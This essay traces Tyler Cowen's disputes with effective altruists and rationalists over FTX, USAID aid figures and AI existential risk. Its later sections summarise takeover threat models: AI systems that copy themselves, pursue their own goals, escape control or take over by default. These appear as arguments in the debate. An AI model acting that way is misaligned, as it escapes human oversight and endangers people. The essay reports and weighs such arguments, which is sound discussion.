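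How much a failure at one task counts against someone at another also depends on how similar the tasks are. Suppose a stranger warns of a new pandemic. Bad past forecasts about Ebola and COVID-19 would be a strong reason to ignore him. Elementary errors in a statistics paper would be a weaker reason, and a poor ranking in a video game would hardly matter. Missing the danger at FTX is roughly as relevant as the statistics errors, because judging whether a donor is honest takes different knowledge from judging whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, but both require care and a willingness to imagine the worst.

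People outside EA also missed the fraud, including Cowen and the investors who had valued FTX at $32 billion. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX*, a critic who had long accused EA of taking utilitarianism too literally wrote that almost no one in EA who received FTX money knew how much risk Bankman-Fried was taking.

Cowen's argument depends on his remark about closeness, because missing the fraud says little about the staff's judgment unless good judges in their position would often have caught it. Suppose the fund's staff are equally likely to be good or poor judges of risk. If good judges would have missed the fraud 90 percent of the time and poor ones 98 percent, then learning that the staff missed it lowers the chance that they are good only from 50 to 48 percent. If good judges would have missed it only half the time and poor ones 95 percent, the chance drops to about 34 percent. The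 staff were close to Bankman-Fried, but they gave his money away and did not run his exchange, so the first set of numbers seems nearer the truth for the fraud itself. It is harder to excuse them if they never planned for the money to run out, because even someone who suspected no crime could see that billions promised by a three-year-old crypto company might never arrive.

One of the better replies was that effective altruists had never tried to make a forecast about FTX, so they had not made a bad one. The Future Fund had held a public competition for project ideas, and anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed investigating its donor. If the problem was that nobody imagined the danger, the lesson is to worry more about dangers that nobody has listed. The philosopher Toby Ord had already allowed for these in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the risk of existential catastrophe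 this century from unforeseen human activities at about 1 in 30. If the reply is right, FTX does not discredit the forecasts longtermists had made, but it does show that longtermists can overlook a threat entirely.

Cowen's last step is to argue that because forecasts can't be trusted, funders should support talent and institutions. FTX, the case he chose, supports only half of that conclusion. It was a failure of institutions, and a proper board might have stopped it. But it was also a failure in judging talent, since Bankman-Fried was the kind of gifted, driven founder Cowen admired. Doubting longtermists' forecasts also doesn't make the danger smaller. If they are poor at estimating risks, the true risks could be higher than they think as easily as lower.

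### Whether the movement would survive

Cowen's other posts that week were kinder to EA. Marginal Revolution's *Is the EA movement dead?* (2022) opens with "No." He wrote that he was not "an EA person" but sympathised with considerable parts of the movement. He thought money had helped it attract young people but was not why they came. He noted that the Benthamites had influenced policy a great deal without much money, and that libertarianism had arguably peaked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it had much less money than it did later. EA was not poor anyway, since Open Philanthropy, its other large funder, had spent more than $400 million in 2021.

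He expected effective altruists to spend the next few months advertising their attachment to virtue ethics, which judges people by their character rather than the results of their actions. He found this understandable but boring. Grandmother's common-sense morality, he wrote, does not tell you to fly to Africa to save starving children. He disagreed with the sharper forms of EA but found them more useful and interesting than the "namby-pamby versions". The post ends with a speech by Tyrone, the alter ego Cowen uses for outrageous arguments. Tyrone hails Bankman-Fried as a Judas who sacrificed his own reputation so that EA's ideas could live forever.

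Cowen seemed harsher in *What rises and falls in status through the FTX story?* (2022). He listed effective altruism and the idea of earning money to give it away as falling in status, and common-sense morality, corporate boards and the nineteenth-century novel as rising. He described effective altruism as a "totalizing worldview" that had enabled some undesirable weirdness, and wrote that glorifying expected value leads people "violently astray". But the list is weak evidence of his own opinion, because status depends on what other people think and he thanked several unnamed people for helping to write it.

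In *How to process the FTX news — a test* (2022), he had also warned readers that if their first reaction was to condemn EA, utilitarianism or crypto more strongly, this was "a kind of red flag" about their thinking, even if they might be right. He advised them to file the event away as one data point and consider better questions, such as which parts of Bankman-Fried's worldview were still correct and would now be undervalued. That advice fits badly with his post just before it, *A simple point about existential risk*, in which he used a single data point to raise a general doubt about longtermist forecasting. His Bloomberg column that week was about crypto rather than EA, and discussed whether one dominant clearinghouse, a body that settles trades between firms, might make crypto more stable and easier to regulate.

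A month later, after more details had emerged, Cowen still judged EA strongly positive on balance in his prepared remarks at St Andrews. The remarks did not mention FTX.

Cowen's forecast has held up fairly well, though people in EA disagree about the movement's health. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* quotes the 2026 progress report of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, in which the centre gives growth figures and says it has largely succeeded in getting past talk of EA's "death". The critic who quotes the report still thinks EA is dying. Cowen had also written that the number of future EA billionaires had probably fallen, but not to zero, and that the next ones might choose different labels. Effective altruists can now look to another successful startup, whose founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth.

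### The dispute over USAID

Cowen's quarrel with Alexander in May 2025 began with foreign aid. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the agency that handled most American aid, and on 20 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate that only 12 cents of every dollar had been reaching the recipient. In *The allocation of US AID funds* (2025), Cowen presented this as a claim that nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) had "pocketed" the other 88 cents. He tried to check it with o3, an AI model from OpenAI, and got the answer that before 2017 usually 75 to 90 percent of USAID's money had gone through NGOs, contractors and international agencies rather than directly to governments or local groups. Cowen wrote that he supported vaccine programmes and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, and that not all spending through third parties is wasteful. But he concluded that "something seems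 badly off here", and complained that USAID's defenders had not been keen to discuss such estimates.

The 12 percent figure is the share of USAID's funding that went directly to local organisations abroad. PolitiFact (2025) had traced it in February to a report by the agency, which put the share at about 12.1 percent for 2024. The rest paid for aid that other groups delivered or passed on. The Center for Global Development's *No, 90 Percent of Aid Is Not Skimmed Off* lists HIV drugs, emergency food and malaria bed nets among the things it bought. Elon Musk had spread an earlier version of the claim by quoting Walter Kerr, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for more effective aid. Kerr told Glenn Kessler, a newspaper fact-checker, that he had meant only the share going to local organisations.

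Alexander wrote that Cowen's post had made him "a new level of angry". In *Contra MR On Charity Regrants*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he explained that USAID funds other organisations rather than giving money directly to the poor. It often chose American ones because it feared corruption, had to enforce complicated rules, or was required to by Congress. He put their average overhead at about 30 percent. He then applied Cowen's criticism to Cowen's own Mercatus Center, which also passes donors' money to other groups. Using an estimate from o3, he wrote that Mercatus and its university would take about 40 percent of a federal research grant for overhead.

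In *So many mistakes* (2025), Cowen answered that Emergent Ventures spends only 2 percent on overhead, or 5 percent where dealing with banks is difficult. He added that Mercatus neither seeks nor receives federal research money, and that the university would take no share of that money if it did. He also said he had never endorsed Rubio's claim, since his check had found that the money was "channelled through" NGOs, not kept by them.

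In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander conceded a large error. The 30 percent overhead figure he had used was a rate that charities negotiate with the government for accounting purposes, and it greatly exaggerates what they spend on administration. Catholic Relief Services, the largest USAID partner he could find, had a negotiated rate of 27 percent but spent only 6.3 percent of its budget on administration and fundraising. It passed about a fifth of its money to other groups. Even if they all spent 6 percent of that money on overhead, the total would be about 7.2 percent, compared with the 40 percent he had imagined. He added the error to his public list of mistakes. He also apologised if he had implied that Mercatus took federal money, though he noted that it rents its offices from the university at $1 for 28 years, which helps keep its costs down.

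| | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio | 12% | Money paid directly to local organisations, which he presented as all that reached recipients |
| Cowen, from o3 | 75–90% | Money sent through third parties before 2017 |
| Alexander, first post | about 30% | A negotiated accounting rate, which he took for overhead |
| Alexander, follow-up | at most about 7.2% | Administrative costs at Catholic Relief Services, counting groups it funds |

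The correction weakened Alexander's comparison with Mercatus but strengthened his main case, because it left much less waste to find. He did not withdraw his central complaint. A reader who sees Rubio's 88 percent, then a "fact check" that gives 75 to 90 percent, then the remark that something is badly off, will naturally conclude that Rubio was roughly right. Alexander counted 22 commenters on Marginal Revolution who had read it that way, as had economists at Yale and the Center for Global Development. Cowen is correct that he never wrote that NGOs kept the money. But he set out to check Rubio's claim, checked a different one, and never told readers that Rubio's was false.

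In his reply, Cowen argued against channelling aid through American NGOs. He preferred an earlier period when USAID relied less on them, and he thought they had partly captured the agency. He suggested that if a country has no trustworthy local institutions to fund, perhaps the aid should go elsewhere, even though that would favour somewhat richer countries. He found it plausible that a "pretty radical clearing away" of NGO contracts was the best way to start, but admitted that this was debatable. Alexander asked whether choosing countries by their institutions meant sending charity to Switzerland. He said he would have supported a careful move toward local groups if evidence showed that they were more efficient. Instead, he wrote, the government had ended almost all the programmes with no plan to replace them, and several million people would probably die. He asked Cowen to say plainly whether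 he condemned that.

They also argued about tone. Alexander had written that smearing aid workers as grifters made Trump and Rubio the sort of people for whom even a merciful God would create Hell. Cowen pointed to recent political killings and assassination attempts and asked, "Is that how the rationalist community should be presenting itself?" Alexander answered that he was recommending damnation, not murder, and that Cowen himself had called supporters of drug price controls "supervillains".

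In his rebuke, Cowen treated one angry blogger as the voice of a whole community. He defended his judgment by writing that he had lived among Washington's NGOs for almost forty years, and that many people with common sense could see that they were wasteful in ways that measured overhead does not capture. He had expressed the same distrust of explicit reasons at St Andrews. He may be right about the waste, since an efficiently run programme can still be useless. Alexander replied that a blogger should give evidence instead of credentials, and that the aid experts he had consulted agreed with him. Cowen did not estimate the waste, so his readers had to trust his experience.

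## How this history shapes the dispute over AI risk

Two years before they argued about foreign aid, Cowen and Alexander argued about whether artificial intelligence might kill everyone. Cowen's position grew out of views on war he had set out in 2018, when he still spoke of AI mainly as a source of growth.

### From nuclear war to AI

In their 2018 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin asked Cowen how likely it was that humans and any successor species would be gone in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years. Cowen said the chance was extremely small for the next century. For 1,000 years he said at least 10 percent, but he meant a collapse into a much poorer world ruled by violent roving bands, with some people still alive. His worry was war. He put the risk of nuclear war below 1 percent a year, and guessed there was a 5 percent chance that two countries would trade single nuclear strikes within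 30 years.

Cowen listed AI and the internet among the breakthroughs that might bring the next spurt of growth. When Wiblin asked which technologies could change humanity's course as nuclear weapons had, he named genetic engineering and better drugs. He thought most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried" about genetic engineering. He reasoned that civilisation was doing well by past standards, so a change possibly bigger than nuclear weapons gave people more reason to worry than to cheer.

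When Cowen spoke at St Andrews in December 2022, ChatGPT had been out for two weeks and many effective altruists considered AI the greatest existential risk. Cowen disagreed, saying he was at least 50 times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists he knew who worried more about AI. He granted that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but expected it to set civilisation back many millennia, with no obvious path to recovery and no defence against an asteroid in the meantime.

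Cowen thought Ukraine and Taiwan were the most likely triggers for war, and he didn't think that he or effective altruists had anything special to add on either. If war is the main danger, he said, then worrying about existential risk is an ordinary foreign policy concern, like that of American officials in 1953, and effective altruism is no longer special. That may be true, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

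Cowen next argued that even a small yearly risk of major nuclear war adds up over time. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, for example, the chance of avoiding such a war for 1,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of avoiding one for 30,000 years, the date Cowen used for colonising the galaxy, would be about one in 11 trillion. He gave no yearly figure of his own and thought the true one was smaller than most people believe, but he expected more and more people to be able to destroy a large part of the world as weapons got cheaper. He concluded that hopes of trillions of future beings resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven should decide how you live.

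Cowen had used the same logic in the 51 percent bet he put to Bankman-Fried eleven months earlier, where repeating an attractive gamble leads to near-certain ruin. Here the conclusion depends on the risk staying constant or rising. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the chance of a war ever happening is only about 18 percent. Even at a constant rate, halving the yearly risk extends the expected wait for a war from 1,000 years to 2,000. Wiblin had argued in 2018 that a high yearly risk probably leaves a lot of room to lower it, and Cowen had agreed. Cowen's arithmetic gives us good reason to leave galaxies out of our plans, but no reason to care less about survival.

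At St Andrews, Cowen conceded that if someone had a magic wand that could stop AI everywhere, he could see the case for waving it. But he thought the real question was whether the United States or China would come first, since the United Nations is powerless and China is developing AI too. He wanted the United States to win and favoured going "full steam ahead". He admitted that he was partly taking his own side, though he thought there were broadly utilitarian reasons as well.

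He also doubted that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would succeed. If AI is powerful enough to destroy everything, the danger depends on the least safe system. Success in 97 percent of cases would be phenomenal, but the AIs in the other 3 percent could reproduce and take over. If each powerful system independently has a 3 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that none does drops below half with 23 systems and below 5 percent with 100. Cowen also suspected, without giving evidence, that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do.

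These claims are hard to reconcile. If a few bad systems can ruin everyone, it hardly matters which country built the others, and a race leaves both countries less time to find the bad ones. An American lead matters most if AI is a weapon that people control. Cowen could answer that the well-behaved systems might contain the bad ones, but then alignment work is worth more than he allowed.

### Radical agnosticism

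Cowen gave his fullest statement on AI risk in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", because the United States had dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and technology had not changed radically. He argued that AI was about to change technology radically, and that Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance and the safety it provided. He thought hardly anyone was ready for this, and described almost every response he saw, optimistic or pessimistic, as a way of coping.

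Cowen compared AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody foresaw these effects at the start, he argued, yet anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He said the same of fire and fossil fuels. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting their medium- or long-term effects.

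Cowen therefore refused to argue on their own terms with people who predict extinction. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which meant treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. It distressed him to read about people who had argued themselves into fearing AI. He argued that because destroying is easier than creating, it is easier to describe how everything blows up than how a complicated society will hold together. The longer people reason from a blank slate, he thought, the gloomier they get and the more they believe they can predict the future. He was especially wary of a "nine-part argument" built on concepts first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier, which reflected his old complaint that rationalists mistake one group's way of thinking for a neutral view.

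Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground was not an option, because the stable period was ending anyway. The remaining question was whether we would "at least get something for our trouble". He thought AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. Waiting might mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation when countries could not even revive the World Trade Organization. He added that a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence might lack the confidence to survive.

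Cowen still supported "constructive work" on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. This position is milder than his suspicion three months earlier that such people had made AI more dangerous. It is also what one would expect of someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely.

### The replies of Alexander and Mowshowitz

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He reduced Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander thought we would probably survive, putting the risk that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty.

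Alexander asked readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. He then considered three defenses of Cowen, one of which is that things that could kill all of humanity almost never do, so we should assume a low risk until someone gives a strong argument for a higher one. But the estimate depends on what you compare AI with. The risk seems close to zero if you compare it with the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming, none of which wiped out humanity. It seems close to 100 percent if you compare it with the roughly dozen occasions, by Alexander's count, when a more intelligent human species arose and wiped out its predecessor.

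Another defence is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. Alexander pointed out that you could halve this by inventing another hundred stories about friendly aliens. The remaining defence is that we should ignore a danger until someone proves it. He compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but nobody had yet looked for any. He wrote that if you cannot prove something either way, you have to make your best guess, and he asked Cowen for his, since "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent.

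Alexander also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. This runs into the problem he had just described. A person who knows nothing gets 50 percent by dividing the future into extinction and survival, and 1 percent by dividing it into a hundred stories, so ignorance alone doesn't support any number. This is a bigger problem for Cowen, who had called extinction unlikely on the basis of ignorance, than for Alexander, who said he had reached his 33 percent by thinking about the question at length.

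Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who writes long surveys of AI news, went through the essay passage by passage. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every past technology and thought GPT-4 was worth having, but he regarded more capable AI as different in kind. A printing press multiplies what people do, but an AI system smarter and faster than we are could make copies of itself and act on its own goals, so we can learn little about it from the good record of earlier tools.

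Mowshowitz also asked what counts as a specific scenario. Nobody could have foreseen in detail what fire would lead to, but someone could have guessed correctly that humans would use it to master more of nature, spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. He thought his own fear was equally general. It was that if people create something much more capable than themselves and give it goals, it will by default take control, because control helps with almost any goal. He argued that the world suits humans because human intelligence has been shaping it without a rival, and that most futures shaped by something else would contain little that we value. On this view, a great many scenarios lead to extinction, so their combined probability need not be small even if each one is unlikely.

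Mowshowitz did not recognise his own thinking in Cowen's description of people talking themselves into doom. He would not board the plane even if it had a 90 percent chance of landing safely. If we must all fly someday, he wrote, we should work on making planes safer first. He accepted that the race with China might leave no good choice, for example if an American AI would kill everyone with 50 percent probability and a Chinese one with 75 percent. In that case, he thought, we should go ahead with heavy hearts and not treat the 50 percent as if it were nearly zero.

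His case depends on his claim that control goes by default to whatever is most capable. If that is right, it doesn't matter that the details are unpredictable, but otherwise much of his confidence is unjustified. Cowen never argued that the claim was wrong, having ruled out arguing on those terms.

### Where the agnosticism stops

Cowen made his own forecasts in the essay. He expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, thought it could extend American dominance, and dismissed international cooperation. The claim about cooperation is the easiest to reconcile with his agnosticism, because he had exempted the short term from it and countries were visibly cooperating badly in 2023. But he had told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that nuclear weapons had spread more slowly than many people expected, and agreements among rivals are part of the reason.

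Cowen's claim about American leadership requires him to predict further ahead, because it assumes that the country that builds AI first can control it. Mowshowitz expected AI to escape control, and by Cowen's own account nobody can know whether it will.

Cowen was also willing to estimate the risk of war, giving Wiblin the 5 percent figure even though he said we don't understand nuclear stability very well. Unlike AI takeovers, wars have a long historical record, which partly explains why he treated the two differently. But Alexander was asking him only for a rough guess despite the uncertainty.

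In a 2018 remark about genetic engineering, Cowen advised worry about a powerful and unpredictable technology, but in 2023 he advised going ahead with AI. He had thought in 2018 that civilisation was on an acceptable path. By 2023 he believed the period of calm was ending whatever anyone did, so caution no longer seemed to protect anything. His position is consistent, but it depends on a prediction about the world without AI.

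*Stubborn Attachments* suggests another way to read the essay. Cowen told Wiblin that even stopping at a traffic light changes when people conceive children, and so who is born and perhaps whether there is another Hitler. His solution was to pursue a goal large enough to rise above this "froth" of uncertainty, and he chose growth. Applied to AI, this means ignoring detailed forecasts and backing what has made people better off before. Mowshowitz read the essay in much this way, but objected that growth has been good for people because people were directing it.

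### Models, peer review and markets

Cowen also criticised how people who worry about AI risk made their case. In a 2023 podcast interview he said that after about 20 years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk, he could not find a single model of it. He wanted them to join ordinary scientific discourse and stop writing long online essays that pile one argument on another.

His critics named several models, including Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computers would be powerful enough for transformative AI, Tom Davidson's study of how quickly AI might then improve, and work on automation by Cowen's colleague Hanson. But these models cover timing and economic growth. They do not estimate whether AI would kill people, which is the most important question, so Cowen's complaint still applies there. Critics also replied that equations suit the technical questions but not the political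 ones. For example, physicists can model a nuclear explosion but have no equation for whether a government will decide to build a bomb.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. A blogger who writes as titotal criticized the forecasting model behind it, and in June 2025 Cowen quoted those criticisms at length in a Marginal Revolution post, *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*.

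The model extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. This is true wherever the curve starts, so titotal complained that it would reach infinity within a few years even if today's AI could only manage tasks lasting nanoseconds. Titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the past data equally well but gave very different predictions.

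Cowen wrote that he had long said "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and saw the episode as vindication. He called a reply by some of the forecasters a "not very good non-response". Mowshowitz found it strange to conclude from the criticism that the forecasters should have submitted the scenario to a journal. One of his readers explained that peer review is meant to produce such criticism before publication.

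The errors support Cowen's demand for scrutiny, but an unpaid blogger provided that scrutiny, and did so because the forecasters had published a formal model for people to check. The criticism also concerned how soon powerful AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. And the demand for models fits poorly with the 2023 essay. If nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, a better model would only strengthen the illusion that somebody can. Cowen can answer that people who insist on forecasting should at least follow the usual standards of science.

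Faults in an argument don't make its conclusion false, and AI has since advanced very quickly. In September 2026, Cowen's co-blogger drew attention to this progress in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026), which quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI starts to transform the world beyond recognition, "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He no longer expected anyone to ever need him to prove a theorem.

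Cowen has come to see AI as much more important since 2018. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes the monograph he released that March on the rise and decline of marginalism, the style of economic reasoning his blog is named after. The monograph's subtitle refers to a "Pending AI Revolution", and in the last chapter he discusses why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. The post's title is a joke about Cowen waiting for the machines to take over.

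That summer Cowen also signed a public letter on AI called "We Must Act Now". *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026) lists him and Tabarrok among the signers, alongside Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, economists well to their left. Basharzad objected that fear of new technology is nothing new, much as Cowen had in 2023. Cowen's signature suggests that he now sees some need for collective action on AI, but it does not show that he has come to fear extinction, since people sign such appeals for many reasons, including concern about jobs.

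In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, set off a surge of public concern by warning that AI could wipe out humans. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, describes Coxon telling a television interviewer that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, thought some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative. Cowen, meanwhile, was still challenging people who worry about AI risk, asking them for predictions that investors could use, according to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*

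Yglesias, a political commentator, answered that worriers had been giving investment advice all along, most of it optimistic. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommended options that pay only if the stock market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this has a real chance of killing everyone. For most investors only the first belief matters, so worriers and enthusiasts make the same trades.

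A bet on extinction never pays, because nobody would be left to collect. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction and an 80 percent chance that shares triple should still buy shares if they want to be rich in the futures where they survive. People who expected to die soon might also borrow and spend, and interest rates would rise if enough of them did. But people who expect to be much richer borrow more too, so high rates would not show which outcome borrowers expected. Cowen's challenge can therefore test whether people worried about AI foresaw its economic importance, as those Yglesias listened to did, but not whether they are right about the danger.

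Surveys of researchers partly meet Cowen's earlier demand for scientific standards. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These results make it hard to keep treating the fear as peculiar to LessWrong, although a survey does not provide a model, and a radical agnostic can say that experts are guessing too. Alexander also notes that AI companies have begun to suggest coordinating to slow AI down, which Cowen had ruled out in 2022 and again in 2023.
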